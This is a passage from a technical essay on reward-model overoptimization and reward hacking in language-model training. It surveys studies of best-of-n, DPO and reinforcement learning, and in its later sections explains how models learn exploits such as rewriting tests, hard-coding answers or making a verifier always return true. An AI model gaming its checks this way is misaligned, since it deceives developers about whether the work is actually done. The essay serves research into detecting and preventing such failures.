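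Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at nearly the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although the larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. If a more capable policy were better at finding the reward model's errors, the larger one should have peaked earlier. Two sizes are too few to rule out that much stronger models would be better at finding these errors.

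A KL penalty kept the policy from moving as far but left the gold score at any given KL unchanged, so its effect resembled stopping training early. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between the two scores. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend heavily on their training settings.

Retraining the reward model along the way should help more, according to their formula. If training covers the distance d in k equal stages, each with a new reward model, and every stage follows the same curve, the total gain is k times the gain at d/k, which works out as

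R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

In the example above, four stages would raise the gold score at d = 7.4 from 0.74 to 1.76. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every stage and that the distances add up. The study tested neither assumption.

Gao and colleagues also used the formulas to distinguish the causes of failure. If the errors were independent and normal, the gold score would keep rising with the proxy score, so such errors can't explain its fall. They attributed the fall, and most of the β term, to extremal failures, in which the policy produces responses unlike the reward model's training data. That explanation is plausible for reinforcement learning, but less clearly so for best-of-n, where each winning response is still drawn from the initial policy. Heavy-tailed errors could also make the gold score fall under best-of-n.

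### Limits of a synthetic gold score

One example from the study shows that the gold score can miss a bad answer. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 described a tornado and had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34, which is ordinary overoptimization. But the best of 30,000 described a pothole as "a structural vulnerability" that lets water in, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

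The gold model also makes errors, and an experiment that treats it as the true goal counts those errors as successes. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want, and that different reward models may make correlated errors. If the proxy and the gold model overrate the same responses, the gold curve will look better than a curve based on human judgment. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the shape of the decline than for its size or where it starts for real users.

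The study also doesn't cover policies that deliberately manipulate their reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and cautioned that the curves might not hold for models that can.

### Why theory predicts closer agreement

The large difference in KL is surprising because, in theory, best-of-n comes close to the best that reinforcement learning can do. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, compared best-of-n with the policy that has the highest average proxy reward within a given limit on KL. To simplify the problem, they assumed that the model draws each of the m tokens in a response independently from the same distribution, and that the reward is a sum of separate rewards for the tokens.

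In the theorem, the number of samples n grows exponentially with the response length m, as n = e^(mδ), where δ is the KL budget per token. As m grows, the average reward per token under best-of-n approaches that of the best policy, and the KL divergence per token between the two policies approaches zero.

Among long random responses, the share with an unusually high average reward per token shrinks exponentially with length. With e^(mδ) draws, best-of-n finds responses up to the level where this share is about e^(−mδ). Nearly all the responses at that level have about the same mix of tokens as the best policy produces, so best-of-n arrives at that mix without anyone calculating it.

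In real language models, each token depends on the ones before it. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extended the theorem to models whose next token depends on a limited stretch of recent text, with a reward that adds up scores for such stretches. This removes the least realistic assumption. But a reward model scores a whole response, and adding up scores for short passages does not measure whether an argument is coherent.

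They also worked out when the two policies are identical for a single-token output, assuming continuous scores. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of an output at rank q by nqⁿ⁻¹, while the best policy multiplies it by a constant times e^(U/λ). These factors agree for every output only if the scores have a maximum and their distances below it follow an exponential distribution.

The theorem shows only that the KL divergence per token vanishes, and the total can still grow as responses get longer. The number of samples needed also soon becomes impossible. At 0.1 nats of KL divergence per token, a response of 100 tokens needs about 22,000 samples, and one of 500 tokens needs about 5 × 10²¹. Yang and colleagues did find close agreement in small numerical tests without long responses. With random distributions over more than 1,000 outputs, the KL divergence between the two policies did not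 exceed 0.01 for any n up to 1,000.

### A comparison without training

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, compared best-of-n with this ideal policy on real text. They took gold scores from a 70-billion-parameter reward model and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 responses. They applied best-of-n to this pool and approximated the ideal policy by weighting each response in proportion to e^(U/λ).

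Their main interest was in the amount of preference data, M, for which Gao and colleagues had not found a clean formula. They proved that, if true rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, the gain in true reward is at most

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL budget and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the policy has no information about the rest. Once K is larger than about ln(pM), a bigger budget cannot raise this upper limit, and the policy risks optimizing the proxy's errors instead.

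The best gold score in the experiments grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, under both best-of-n and reweighting. Using 500 times as many comparisons multiplies √(ln M) by only 1.4. The evidence for this exact formula is mixed, because with the smallest proxy a formula based on ln M fitted about equally well, and slightly better when the labels contained noise. The evidence against growth in proportion to M or √M is much stronger.

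The close match between the two methods suggests that a KL-penalized objective does not in itself give very different results from best-of-n. But the test covers only small amounts of optimization. Unlike reinforcement learning, reweighting a pool of 8,192 responses can't produce a KL divergence above ln 8,192 (9.0 nats) or a response outside the pool.

### Why trained policies still differ

The theorems describe the policy with the highest average proxy score for a given KL budget, which training doesn't necessarily find. When best-of-n beats reinforcement learning at equal KL, as Gao and colleagues found, the trained policy must score well below that optimum.

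This is partly because a language model uses the same weights for every prompt. An update that improves one answer also changes the wording of others, which increases the KL without improving the score. Most of the runs by Gao and colleagues also had no KL penalty, so nothing in the objective discouraged such changes.

The policy-gradient update also favors responses that are already common. Suppose 3% of a model's programs for some task are correct, 1% are wrong but pass the tests, and 96% fail. Best-of-n picks at random among the programs that pass. The ideal policy multiplies the probability of every passing program by the same factor. Both therefore keep the original ratio of three correct programs to every wrong one that passes.

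A policy gradient without a KL penalty makes this ratio more extreme. It samples the correct program three times as often as the wrong one and so reinforces it three times as often, which makes it even more common. If the model has one adjustable number for each of the three outcomes, then by the time 90% of its programs pass, the passing programs include about 29 correct ones for every wrong one. If the starting percentages were reversed, there would be about 29 wrong ones for every correct one. In this simple model, a KL penalty would bring the ratio back to the ideal policy's if training continued to convergence, but practical training stops earlier.

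The tests and the original model are the same in all of these cases, but the share of passing programs that are wrong can be 3%, 25%, 75% or 97%, depending on the optimizer and on which program was more common at the start. A developer can estimate this share from the original model's output with best-of-n, but not with reinforcement learning.

The methods are also hard to compare because best-of-n can't reach the KL that reinforcement learning often does. Matching the 54.6 nats at the peak in the earlier example would take about 10²⁴ samples per prompt. Beyond about ten nats, nobody can test whether best-of-n would do the same damage as reinforcement learning.

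### Overoptimization without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that offline DPO has these problems too, even though it has no separate reward model and the policy never searches for high-scoring responses. They trained Pythia language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 compare the results with the summaries in the dataset. In place of the gold score, they used the share of comparisons that a model won.

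They tested DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of λ. All three use the same margin, but they penalize it differently:

- DPO: −ln σ(margin)
- IPO: (margin − 1)²
- SLiC: max(0, 1 − margin)

DPO's loss keeps falling however wide the margin becomes, so training on a preference pair always moves the policy further. Under SLiC, a pair has no further effect once the margin reaches 1, and IPO reduces the margin if it exceeds 1.

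With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL budget increased. With the looser budgets, models often did best after a quarter of the first pass through the data, then got worse as their KL continued to grow. This decline began before the model had seen any pair twice, so memorizing repeated examples did not cause it. IPO kept KL lower and was less prone to the decline, showing little or none with the largest model.

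The smallest model reached much higher KL values and deteriorated almost immediately. This need not conflict with the finding of Gao and colleagues that the size of the policy made little difference, because in DPO the policy is also the implicit reward model. A larger policy therefore means a larger proxy, and larger proxies reduced overoptimization in both studies.

Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form of Gao's formula for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The fit is therefore good evidence for the hump, but it doesn't show that DPO behaves more like reinforcement learning than like best-of-n.

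Rafailov and colleagues also looked for warning signs in the training statistics. Among models of the same size, the win rate had little or no relation to the loss or to how accurately the implicit reward predicted preferences. The probability of the preferred responses fell during training, but win rates at first improved as it fell. A developer who watched only these statistics would not see when win rates began to decline.

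Response length was one feature the models exploited. It explained more of the implicit reward in small models and under tight KL budgets, which suggests that a model with little capacity to change relies on simple features. Adding a length correction to the training objective changed the trade-off between KL and win rate, but win rate still rose and then fell as KL increased, so length can't fully explain the decline.

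### Responses that the pairs leave out

Rafailov and colleagues propose that the cause is the loss itself, which depends only on the responses in the dataset, a tiny share of all possible responses. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, each with an original probability of 1/3. The dataset contains one pair, in which people preferred the first response to the second, and the third never appears. A policy with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 has the same DPO loss as one with 0.02, 0.01 and 0.97, because in both the first response is twice as likely as the second.

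The second policy gives the unseen response 97% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues give a starker example with three possible responses. The dataset compares only the first two, and each is preferred once. A policy that splits its output evenly between those two minimizes the loss, but so does one that always gives the third.

The KL penalty in DPO's derivation would have prevented this if training had enforced it on every response. But the loss includes the ratio of new to old probabilities only for the recorded responses. When those responses lose probability, the way the network generalizes determines which other responses gain it.

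To see whether this happens in practice, Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on a toy task in which it chose one of three actions at each step. The dataset contained a single preference between two sequences of actions. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to some sequences that were not in the data, while the probabilities of the two sequences in the data fell.

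In reinforcement learning, a policy that gave the unseen response 97% of the time would soon sample it, and the reward model would score it. A low score would make the policy give that response less often, but a mistakenly high score would reinforce it. Offline DPO can't search for a reward model's errors in this way, but it also provides no signal when the policy drifts toward bad responses.

### Later tests

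*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared DPO and PPO on the same starting model, Alpaca-7B. DPO and a related method improved on it, while PPO did relatively poorly because of severe overoptimization. The paper attributes DPO's problems to overfitting its training data, and PPO's to the reward model scoring responses too highly when they are unlike those it learned from. That distinction is useful, but the paper's claim that DPO avoids reward overoptimization is true only in that DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. In Rafailov's experiments, too much DPO training also made the output worse.

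The same rise and fall appeared in *RePO* (2025), which tested a direct preference method whose loss leaves out the original policy. Training therefore did not produce KL as a by-product, so *RePO* measured optimization by the average margin instead. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning still fit the relation between margin and win rate well, with GPT-4 as the judge. Since a different measure of distance gave the same kind of curve, the pattern seems to be more general than any particular formula in KL.

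Training on fresh pairs from the current policy should fix DPO if unseen responses were its only problem. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested online DPO on creative writing. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for a prompt, and a language model judge compared them in both orders. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the gold ratings. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories.

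Fresh pairs did not prevent overoptimization. With one 4-billion-parameter judge, the gold Elo rating of the policy's stories peaked at 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. With an untrained version of the same judge, the rating had a lower peak but was 542 at that step. Larger judges generally produced better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy, which agrees with Gao's finding about larger reward models.

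The study also used a form of reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards to train some of the judges, but not the writers. These judges reasoned before giving a verdict and earned a reward of 1 whenever it matched the gold judge's label. In a test at 4 billion parameters, this training raised accuracy on held-out pairs from 60.0% to 83.2%. The other judges, which learned to give an immediate verdict by imitating the labels, were less accurate at every size.

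The less accurate judges led to policies with higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. Some reasoning judges were also more useful partway through their own training than at the end, when they were more accurate. Accuracy was measured exactly, by comparing each verdict with a label, but only on stories that people had written. The judges' real task was to compare new stories from a policy that was changing in response to their verdicts.

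This agrees with Rafailov's finding that accuracy on recorded preferences poorly predicts how good the resulting policy will be. It doesn't show that reasoning makes judges worse, because the two groups of judges were also trained differently. When Raychev and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with a different learned judge as the gold model, the results were inconclusive, so the ranking of the two kinds of judge may depend on the gold model used.

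## Which exploits reinforcement learning can discover

A policy-gradient update acts on responses the policy has produced, so a flaw in the proxy has no effect until a response exploits it during training. If an exploit appears once and scores well, the update makes it more likely. Later batches then contain more examples, which reinforce it further.

Suppose a company trains a model to write programs, with automated tests as the proxy. Training lasts 1,000 steps, and at each step the model makes 64 complete attempts (rollouts) at each of 1,000 tasks, for a total of 64 million rollouts. An exploit with a probability of one in a million per rollout would appear about 64 times even if training never reinforced it. If the probability were one in ten billion, the chance of the exploit appearing at all would be about 0.6%.

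The log-odds of an exploit with probability p are ln[p/(1 − p)], which is −13.8 at one in a million and 0 at even odds. If each training step adds 0.1 to the log-odds, an exploit that starts at one in a million reaches even odds in about 138 steps. It stays below 1% for the first 92 steps, then rises from 1% to 99% over the next 92. The one-in-ten-billion exploit would need only 230 steps under the same rule, but the company is protected because the model is unlikely ever to produce it.

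A plain policy gradient starts much more slowly, because its signal is proportional to the exploit's probability, p. If the exploit earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0 and the policy has one adjustable number, the exploit's log-odds, then each step raises the log-odds by ηp(1 − p) on average, where η is the step size. With η = 0.4, the average increase is 0.1 at even odds but only 0.0000004 when p is one in a million. From that starting point, the exploit would take about 2.5 million steps to reach even odds.

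An experiment in Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) gives an idea of how quickly reinforcement learning can discover a rewarded behavior in a small language model. The company asked a 1-billion-parameter Llama model for stories about an ancient forest and rewarded it for including a particular word that the prompt did not mention. It used a separate training run for each word it tested.

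| Word | Share of stories at the start | Steps to reach 50% | Average rise in log-odds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | Over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 0.06 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 |

The last column follows from the other two. The rarer words rose more slowly, as the policy-gradient formula predicts, but the difference was much smaller than the formula implies.

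Prime Intellect concluded that there is "no rarity floor for hacks", which is more than the experiment can support. Each run had 100 steps with a batch size of 128, so a word with a frequency of 0.16% would turn up about 20 times without training. A word with a frequency of one in ten million would probably never turn up. The starting frequencies are all multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the company measured them on 640 stories and that "Tuesday" appeared in just one.

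### What makes an exploit easier to find

An exploit is harder to find if it requires a long sequence of unusual actions. If the policy takes each required action with a probability of 10%, it has a one in a million chance of completing a sequence of six and a one in ten billion chance of completing a sequence of ten. Partial reward along the way makes long sequences much easier to find. If every correct action raised the score, a learner that kept each one as soon as it found it would need about ten tries per action, or 100 tries for the sequence of ten.

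Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, showed that partial reward can help a model learn a legitimate skill. They had a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters write programs in an invented language to solve puzzles based on an old computer game. The model solved none of 100 test puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. Training made no progress when only programs that passed every test earned a reward. Rewarding the share of tests passed helped at first, but progress stopped after about 100 steps with almost no complete solutions. The researchers then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. Fewer than 1% of programs passed every test for about 450 steps, and then the share suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

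Easier tasks can have the same effect as partial reward. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) found that mixing them into training let a model learn a task on which it had earned no reward. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves for a simplified setting that a model trained on tasks of different lengths masters the short ones first. Reward on the next length stays near zero for a long time and then rises quickly.

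Developers use these techniques to teach real skills, but the techniques can also lead a model to an exploit. A program that hard-codes the answer to one test earns partial credit, and one that hard-codes two answers earns more. Developers would then get little warning from the long plateau.

Randomness in the policy matters most for exploits that require long sequences of actions. If the probability of each of six required actions falls from 10% to 5%, the exploit's probability falls to one in 64 million, and the expected number of sightings in 64 million attempts falls from 64 to one. If an entropy bonus instead raised each probability to 20%, the expected number would be about 4,100. Sampling settings can also rule out an exploit entirely. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) drew each token only from the most likely options that together had a probability of 95%, so an exploit that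 needed any other token could not appear.

Sampling more attempts per task makes the model more likely to find a rare exploit. Under GRPO, a policy gradient method common in training on math and code, it also strengthens the update from each success. GRPO groups the attempts at each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. A lone success among G attempts therefore gets a normalized score of √(G − 1), which is 3.9 for 16 attempts and 7.9 for 64. Suppose each attempt finds the exploit with a small probability p. Averaged over all groups, most of which contain no success, the push toward the exploit is about p√(G − 1), so going from 16 attempts to 64 roughly doubles it.

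The same calculation shows why exploits spread more easily on hard tasks. If 12 of 16 programs solve the task honestly and one passes by an exploit, the exploit's score is only 0.48, an eighth of what it would get as the only success. Prime Intellect saw something similar when it added a hidden reward for the word "silver" to a writing task that was also graded by checks. The word reached 50% of responses after 38 steps when the model had to pass every check, which it almost never did, and after 77 steps when the reward was an average of seven checks, on which the model could improve gradually. The word also spread quickly on an easy task, taking 47 steps when there was a single check that the model always passed, because every response then got the same task reward and only the hidden reward distinguished them.

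Hints in the prompt affect how likely a model is to try an exploit at the start of training. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models learned to exploit coding tests very slowly unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. Even a prohibition can act as a hint. When Prime Intellect told its model not to write about metals, its use of "silver" began rising sharply at step 41 instead of step 64. A model with 3 billion parameters showed a smaller difference in the same direction. These were apparently single runs, so the order could be partly chance.

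A more capable base policy can produce exploits that a weaker one would find only by accident. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes reasoning by OpenAI models during training, including a plan to make a verification function always return true. More capable models also solve more tasks as intended, which reduces the advantage of exploits, so greater capability could lead to more or less exploitation overall.

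### Sudden drops in earlier experiments

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) gave early evidence that greater capability can make a proxy fail. They trained agents from scratch in simulation to control traffic, set pandemic policy, manage blood glucose and play an Atari game, using nine flawed proxies in total. They defined optimization power as the effective range of policies an agent can search, which depends on its network size, its training time and the precision of its observations and actions. In the main experiments, they varied network size by factors of 100 to 10,000.

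With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and with four of those five it fell suddenly. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a highway. The true goal was short commutes, and the proxy was high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones learned to stop their cars on the ramp so that nobody on the highway had to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the passengers on the ramp stuck there.

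In the Atari game, one proxy rewarded agents for surviving without shooting. Some agents also used a bug to make the simulator freeze their plane at the start of the level.

The sudden drops appeared between separately trained agents of different sizes, not within a single training run. Pan and colleagues did not establish whether the smaller networks never tried blocking the ramp or tried it but failed to learn it. Either way, tests with a small agent would have made the proxy look safe. Gao and colleagues compared two policy sizes and found no such effect.

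### Exploits that spread on coding tasks

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a coding task in which an exploit is easy to carry out. The model receives one file with an arithmetic puzzle, in which it must combine given numbers to reach a target, and another with the test. It can solve the puzzle, change the target or rewrite the test. The proxy is whether the test passes, and the researchers separately check whether the model solved the original puzzle.

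The researchers first trained eight open models directly on this task. Only two learned to exploit it, while the other six got better at the puzzles. The researchers then took models that had not learned to exploit the task and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which were exploits. These models still almost never used exploits at the start of reinforcement learning, but most learned to use them within about 100 steps. The exploit rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80–90% during training, and Qwen2.5-7B used an exploit on 96% of the puzzles in the final test. Llama 3.1 8B's rate stayed near zero throughout.

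A further experiment kept the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and varied the share of exploits. Qwen2.5-3B's exploit rate leveled off at about 19% when exploits made up 5% of the set, and reached roughly half when they made up 10% or 20%. A model that had discovered the weakness during reinforcement learning alone always exploited it by changing the target number, while one that had seen o4-mini's examples almost always rewrote the test. The proxy and the training algorithm were the same, so the difference must come from the models' starting policies.

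Deng and colleagues studied when such exploits emerged in 325 runs with two small Qwen models on programming problems. In most runs, the model could pass by writing its own version of the function that was supposed to test its program. The researchers recorded the first training step at which at least half of the rollouts contained an exploit. This step came earlier with more rollouts per task, as expected from the arithmetic. But a step with 64 rollouts per task requires four times as many rollouts as one with 16, so the saving in rollouts is smaller than the saving in steps.

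A higher exploit rate before training did not always mean an earlier takeover. Task order also mattered, and the exploits took over sooner when training started with the easy tasks. Deng and colleagues suggest that this left the hard tasks for the end, when honest solutions were too rare to compete with exploits. They fitted a simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to choose better task orders for the larger one. With these orders, the takeover in real training came 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary ordering methods, and the share of honest solutions before the takeover was slightly higher.

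In another set of runs, the prompt showed the model some of the tests. At first, programs that passed these tests were more often wrong than hard-coded, but hard-coding eventually dominated, possibly because it works on any task with visible tests, while each faulty algorithm passes by luck on a particular task. Because the tasks share the model's weights, successful hard-coding on one task can make it more likely on all the others. In the simulator, much of the spread also came from a few tasks of this kind.

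### Does training add abilities or sharpen existing ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can discover solutions, including exploits, that the base policy would practically never produce. They usually study this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with their base models on math, coding and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one math benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version in 128 attempts. The researchers concluded that training makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones.

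Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves one problem on 50% of attempts and another on 1%. Its average pass@1 is 25.5%, and its average pass@256 is 96%. If training raises the first rate to 95% and lowers the second to 0.1%, average pass@1 rises to 48%, but average pass@256 falls to 61% because 256 attempts now usually fail to solve the second problem.

This loss of diversity affects anyone who combines reinforcement learning with best-of-n. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen coding model by rewarding it for the share of tests each program passed. The share of problems it solved in one attempt rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but the share it solved within 128 attempts fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. A developer with reliable tests and enough computing power for 128 attempts would have done slightly better without the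 training.

Attempts to prevent the loss have had mixed results. In tests by Yue and colleagues, using 32 rollouts per prompt instead of 8 helped slightly, but adding a KL penalty made pass@128 much worse. Sampling from the trained model with more randomness did not close the gap with the base model. Bagirov and colleagues instead changed the training objective to reward the best response in a group, which improved pass@k at large k. This objective would presumably also preserve rare exploits, since it favors any response that sometimes achieves the highest score.

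Other studies support the sharpening view. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 math problems that a model could solve only after training if it always chose the most likely token. When tokens were sampled randomly instead, the base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to choose between two reasoning strategies if earlier fine-tuning had taught them both, but models that had learned only one did not acquire the other. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (2025) argues that training from human feedback can't produce a solution that has zero probability under the base model. This rules out very little, because a language model normally gives every possible text at least a tiny probability.

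By contrast, the puzzle-solving model trained by Sun and colleagues went from no solutions in 128 attempts to solving the whole test set. Results from longer or larger training runs suggest that both processes occur. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a model with a trillion parameters, pass@1024 rose at first and then leveled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that a model learned to solve some problems it had failed 256 times, but lost the ability to solve a growing number of others as training continued. *KARL* (2026) reported gains at every number of attempts on tasks that require many actions.

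*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a plausible explanation for why studies disagree about whether reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities or only sharpens existing ones. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning extended a model's abilities only if earlier training had covered the task lightly and the practice problems were just beyond what the model could already do. This would explain why studies on familiar math problems mostly find sharpening.

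If the sharpening view were right, any exploit that training could spread would already be among the base policy's possible responses. Developers could then look for exploits before training by sampling a very large number of responses and inspecting the highest-scoring ones, though some exploits might be too rare to find. If training also adds abilities, this search would miss exploits that depend on skills the model acquires later, so developers would have to repeat it during training.

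The two sides disagree less about exploits than about mathematics, because the tests sample at most about a thousand attempts per problem and count a solution as new if it appears in none of them. An exploit with a probability of one in a million would usually count as new, yet a run of 64 million rollouts would contain about 64 examples of it. Raising its probability to one half would be sharpening in the strict sense, but it would be a new behavior for the people who use the model.

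### When training finds no exploit

A training run that finds no exploits is evidence for the proxy only to the extent that it would have found an exploit if one existed. The runs by Deng and colleagues had about 59,000 rollouts on average, so each had about a 6% chance of containing an exploit that appears in one in a million rollouts. If a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the proxy has one such exploit and a 50% chance that it has none, a run of that size without exploits lowers the 50% chance of an exploit only to about 48.5%. If the run had a 90% chance of finding the exploit, the probability would fall to 9%.

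In the first experiment by Khalifa and colleagues, six models learned no exploit, even though the test was easy to rewrite in every run. A small number of examples was enough to make several of them exploit it. The proxy was unsound throughout, so the runs without exploits were evidence only about those models under that training.

EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* considers whether developers could estimate the probability of an exploit and compare it with the number of rollouts they plan. It would be reassuring if the probability were many orders of magnitude too small for the exploit to appear in that many rollouts. To estimate this probability, the researchers started a model's reasoning with text that tended to lead to exploits, then corrected for how unlikely the model was to write that text itself.

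At the first checkpoint, the estimated rate of exploits was three in a billion rollouts, while ordinary sampling gave about three in 10,000. At the sampled rate, a run of 64 million rollouts would produce about 19,000 exploits, but the estimate implies only a 17% chance of seeing any. The estimate was so low because the method looked for deliberate exploits, whereas most early ones seemed accidental. At one early checkpoint, 35 of 56 exploits came after reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". The researchers used supervised fine-tuning on exploits instead of reinforcement learning, so the exact figures may not carry over. But any search that covers only the exploits its designers have in mind would have the same problem.

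A run that finds no exploit is even weaker evidence if the model avoids certain actions during training, because the run then contains no examples of those actions to reinforce. The result also applies only to the optimizer that produced it. A stronger base policy, a reward with more partial credit or a longer run could make a one-in-ten-billion exploit common enough to find, even though the proxy's flaw was there from the start.

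## Feedback control on a biased measurement

Every method so far, from best-of-n to reinforcement learning, generates candidates and favors those with high scores. A thermostat can't do this, because it has only one room and can't rerun the same evening. It measures the temperature, compares the reading with the set point its owner chose, turns the heating up or down according to the difference, and measures again.

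Suppose the owner wants the room at 20°C and sets the thermostat to 20, but the sensor reads 2 degrees high. If the room's temperature is x, the reading is x + 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the room reaches its new temperature before the next reading, and let h be the number of degrees by which the heater warms the room above the outdoor temperature. An integral controller adds a correction to its output after each reading:

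hₜ₊₁ = hₜ + k(20 − reading),

where k is the gain, or the strength of the reaction. If the outdoor temperature is steady, the room warms by as much as h rises, so

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + k(18 − xₜ).

Each adjustment multiplies the room's distance from 18 degrees by 1 − k. A room that starts at 10 degrees comes within a tenth of a degree of that wrong temperature after 42 adjustments if k is 0.1, while a stronger controller, with a k of 0.5, brings it that close in 7.

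Neither the gain nor the weather affects the final temperature, because the controller keeps adding corrections until the reading is exactly 20. If the outdoor temperature falls by 10 degrees, the controller adds 10 degrees of heat and the room returns to 18. The controller offsets the heat lost through an open window in the same way, but it can't correct an error in the reading it relies on.

A proportional controller is simpler. It accumulates nothing and sets the heater to K times the current difference. If the outdoor temperature is T and the sensor reads b degrees high, the room settles at

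x = [T + K(20 − b)] / (1 + K).

With K = 9, a 10-degree fall in the outdoor temperature makes the room 1 degree colder, and a sensor that reads 2 degrees high makes it 1.8 degrees colder. Raising K reduces the effect of the outdoor temperature and increases the effect of the sensor error.

This controller can produce a mild form of overoptimization. If it is 5 degrees outside and the sensor reads 2 degrees low, the room settles at 16.3 degrees with K = 2, at exactly 20 with K = 7.5 and at 21.2 with K = 20. Making the controller stronger first helps and then overheats the room, but never above 22 degrees.

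### When the error grows

The integral controller is safe with a constant offset because the reading still rises by one degree for each degree the room warms. More generally, suppose the reading rises by s degrees when the room warms by one degree. Near the resting point, each adjustment multiplies the distance from that point by 1 − ks, so the distance shrinks only if ks is between 0 and 2.

Suppose the sensor instead follows the rule

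reading = 20 − 0.5(x − 20).

This sensor is exactly right at 20 degrees, but it reads 19 when the room is at 22, so the controller adds heat. Here s is −0.5, and with k = 0.5 the distance from 20 grows by 25% at each adjustment. A room that starts a tenth of a degree too warm is more than 10 degrees too warm after 21 adjustments, and one that starts a tenth of a degree too cold keeps getting colder. At either starting temperature the sensor is wrong by only 0.15 degrees, so an engineer who compared the two sensors only there would prefer it to the one that is always wrong by 2 degrees.

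A hallway thermostat could behave a little like this if people shut the door to the heated room whenever they felt warm. The hallway would cool as the room got hotter.

A second kind of runaway occurs when the reading stops responding. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that underestimate wind speeds above their design limits. If the thermostat's sensor sticks at 17 degrees, the reading stays 3 degrees below the set point. With k = 0.1, the room then warms by 0.3 degrees at each adjustment until the heater reaches its maximum.

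Accumulated corrections can cause trouble even with an accurate sensor. Suppose it is −10 degrees outside and the heater can add at most 25 degrees, so the room stays at 15. With k = 0.1, the controller raises its command by half a degree at each adjustment, although the heater can't deliver any more. After 30 adjustments, the command reaches 40 degrees. If the outdoor temperature then rises to 5, the room heats up to 30 degrees and stays there for 15 adjustments while the command falls back to 25. Engineers call this windup, and they can prevent it by pausing the accumulation when the heater is at its limit. A stuck sensor is harder to handle because its readings look like those from a room with a steady temperature.

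The controller may also affect the sensor directly. Suppose a heating vent blows toward an otherwise accurate thermostat, so that for every 10 degrees the heater adds to the reading, the room warms by only one. When the reading reaches 20, the room is at 11 if it is 10 degrees outside, but only at 2 if it is 0 degrees outside. The offset grows with the amount of heating, so a test with the heater off would not reveal it. This is close to what Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation, the causal failure in which someone changes the measure without changing the goal, though here no one intends to deceive.

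A 2026 talk, *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, proposes analyzing AI training in terms of feedback control. Its model is the Watt governor, which adjusts the supply of steam to match demand. The talk argues for checking whether a proposed improvement in the proxy still comes with a matching improvement in the target, rather than whether the two are correlated. In the vent example, the reading and the room's temperature are perfectly correlated while the heater is off, but when the heater improves the reading, the room's temperature improves by only a tenth as much.

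Delay is dangerous even if the sensor is accurate and nothing interferes with it. If each reading is D adjustments old, the integral controller is stable only if

k < 2 sin[π / (4D + 2)].

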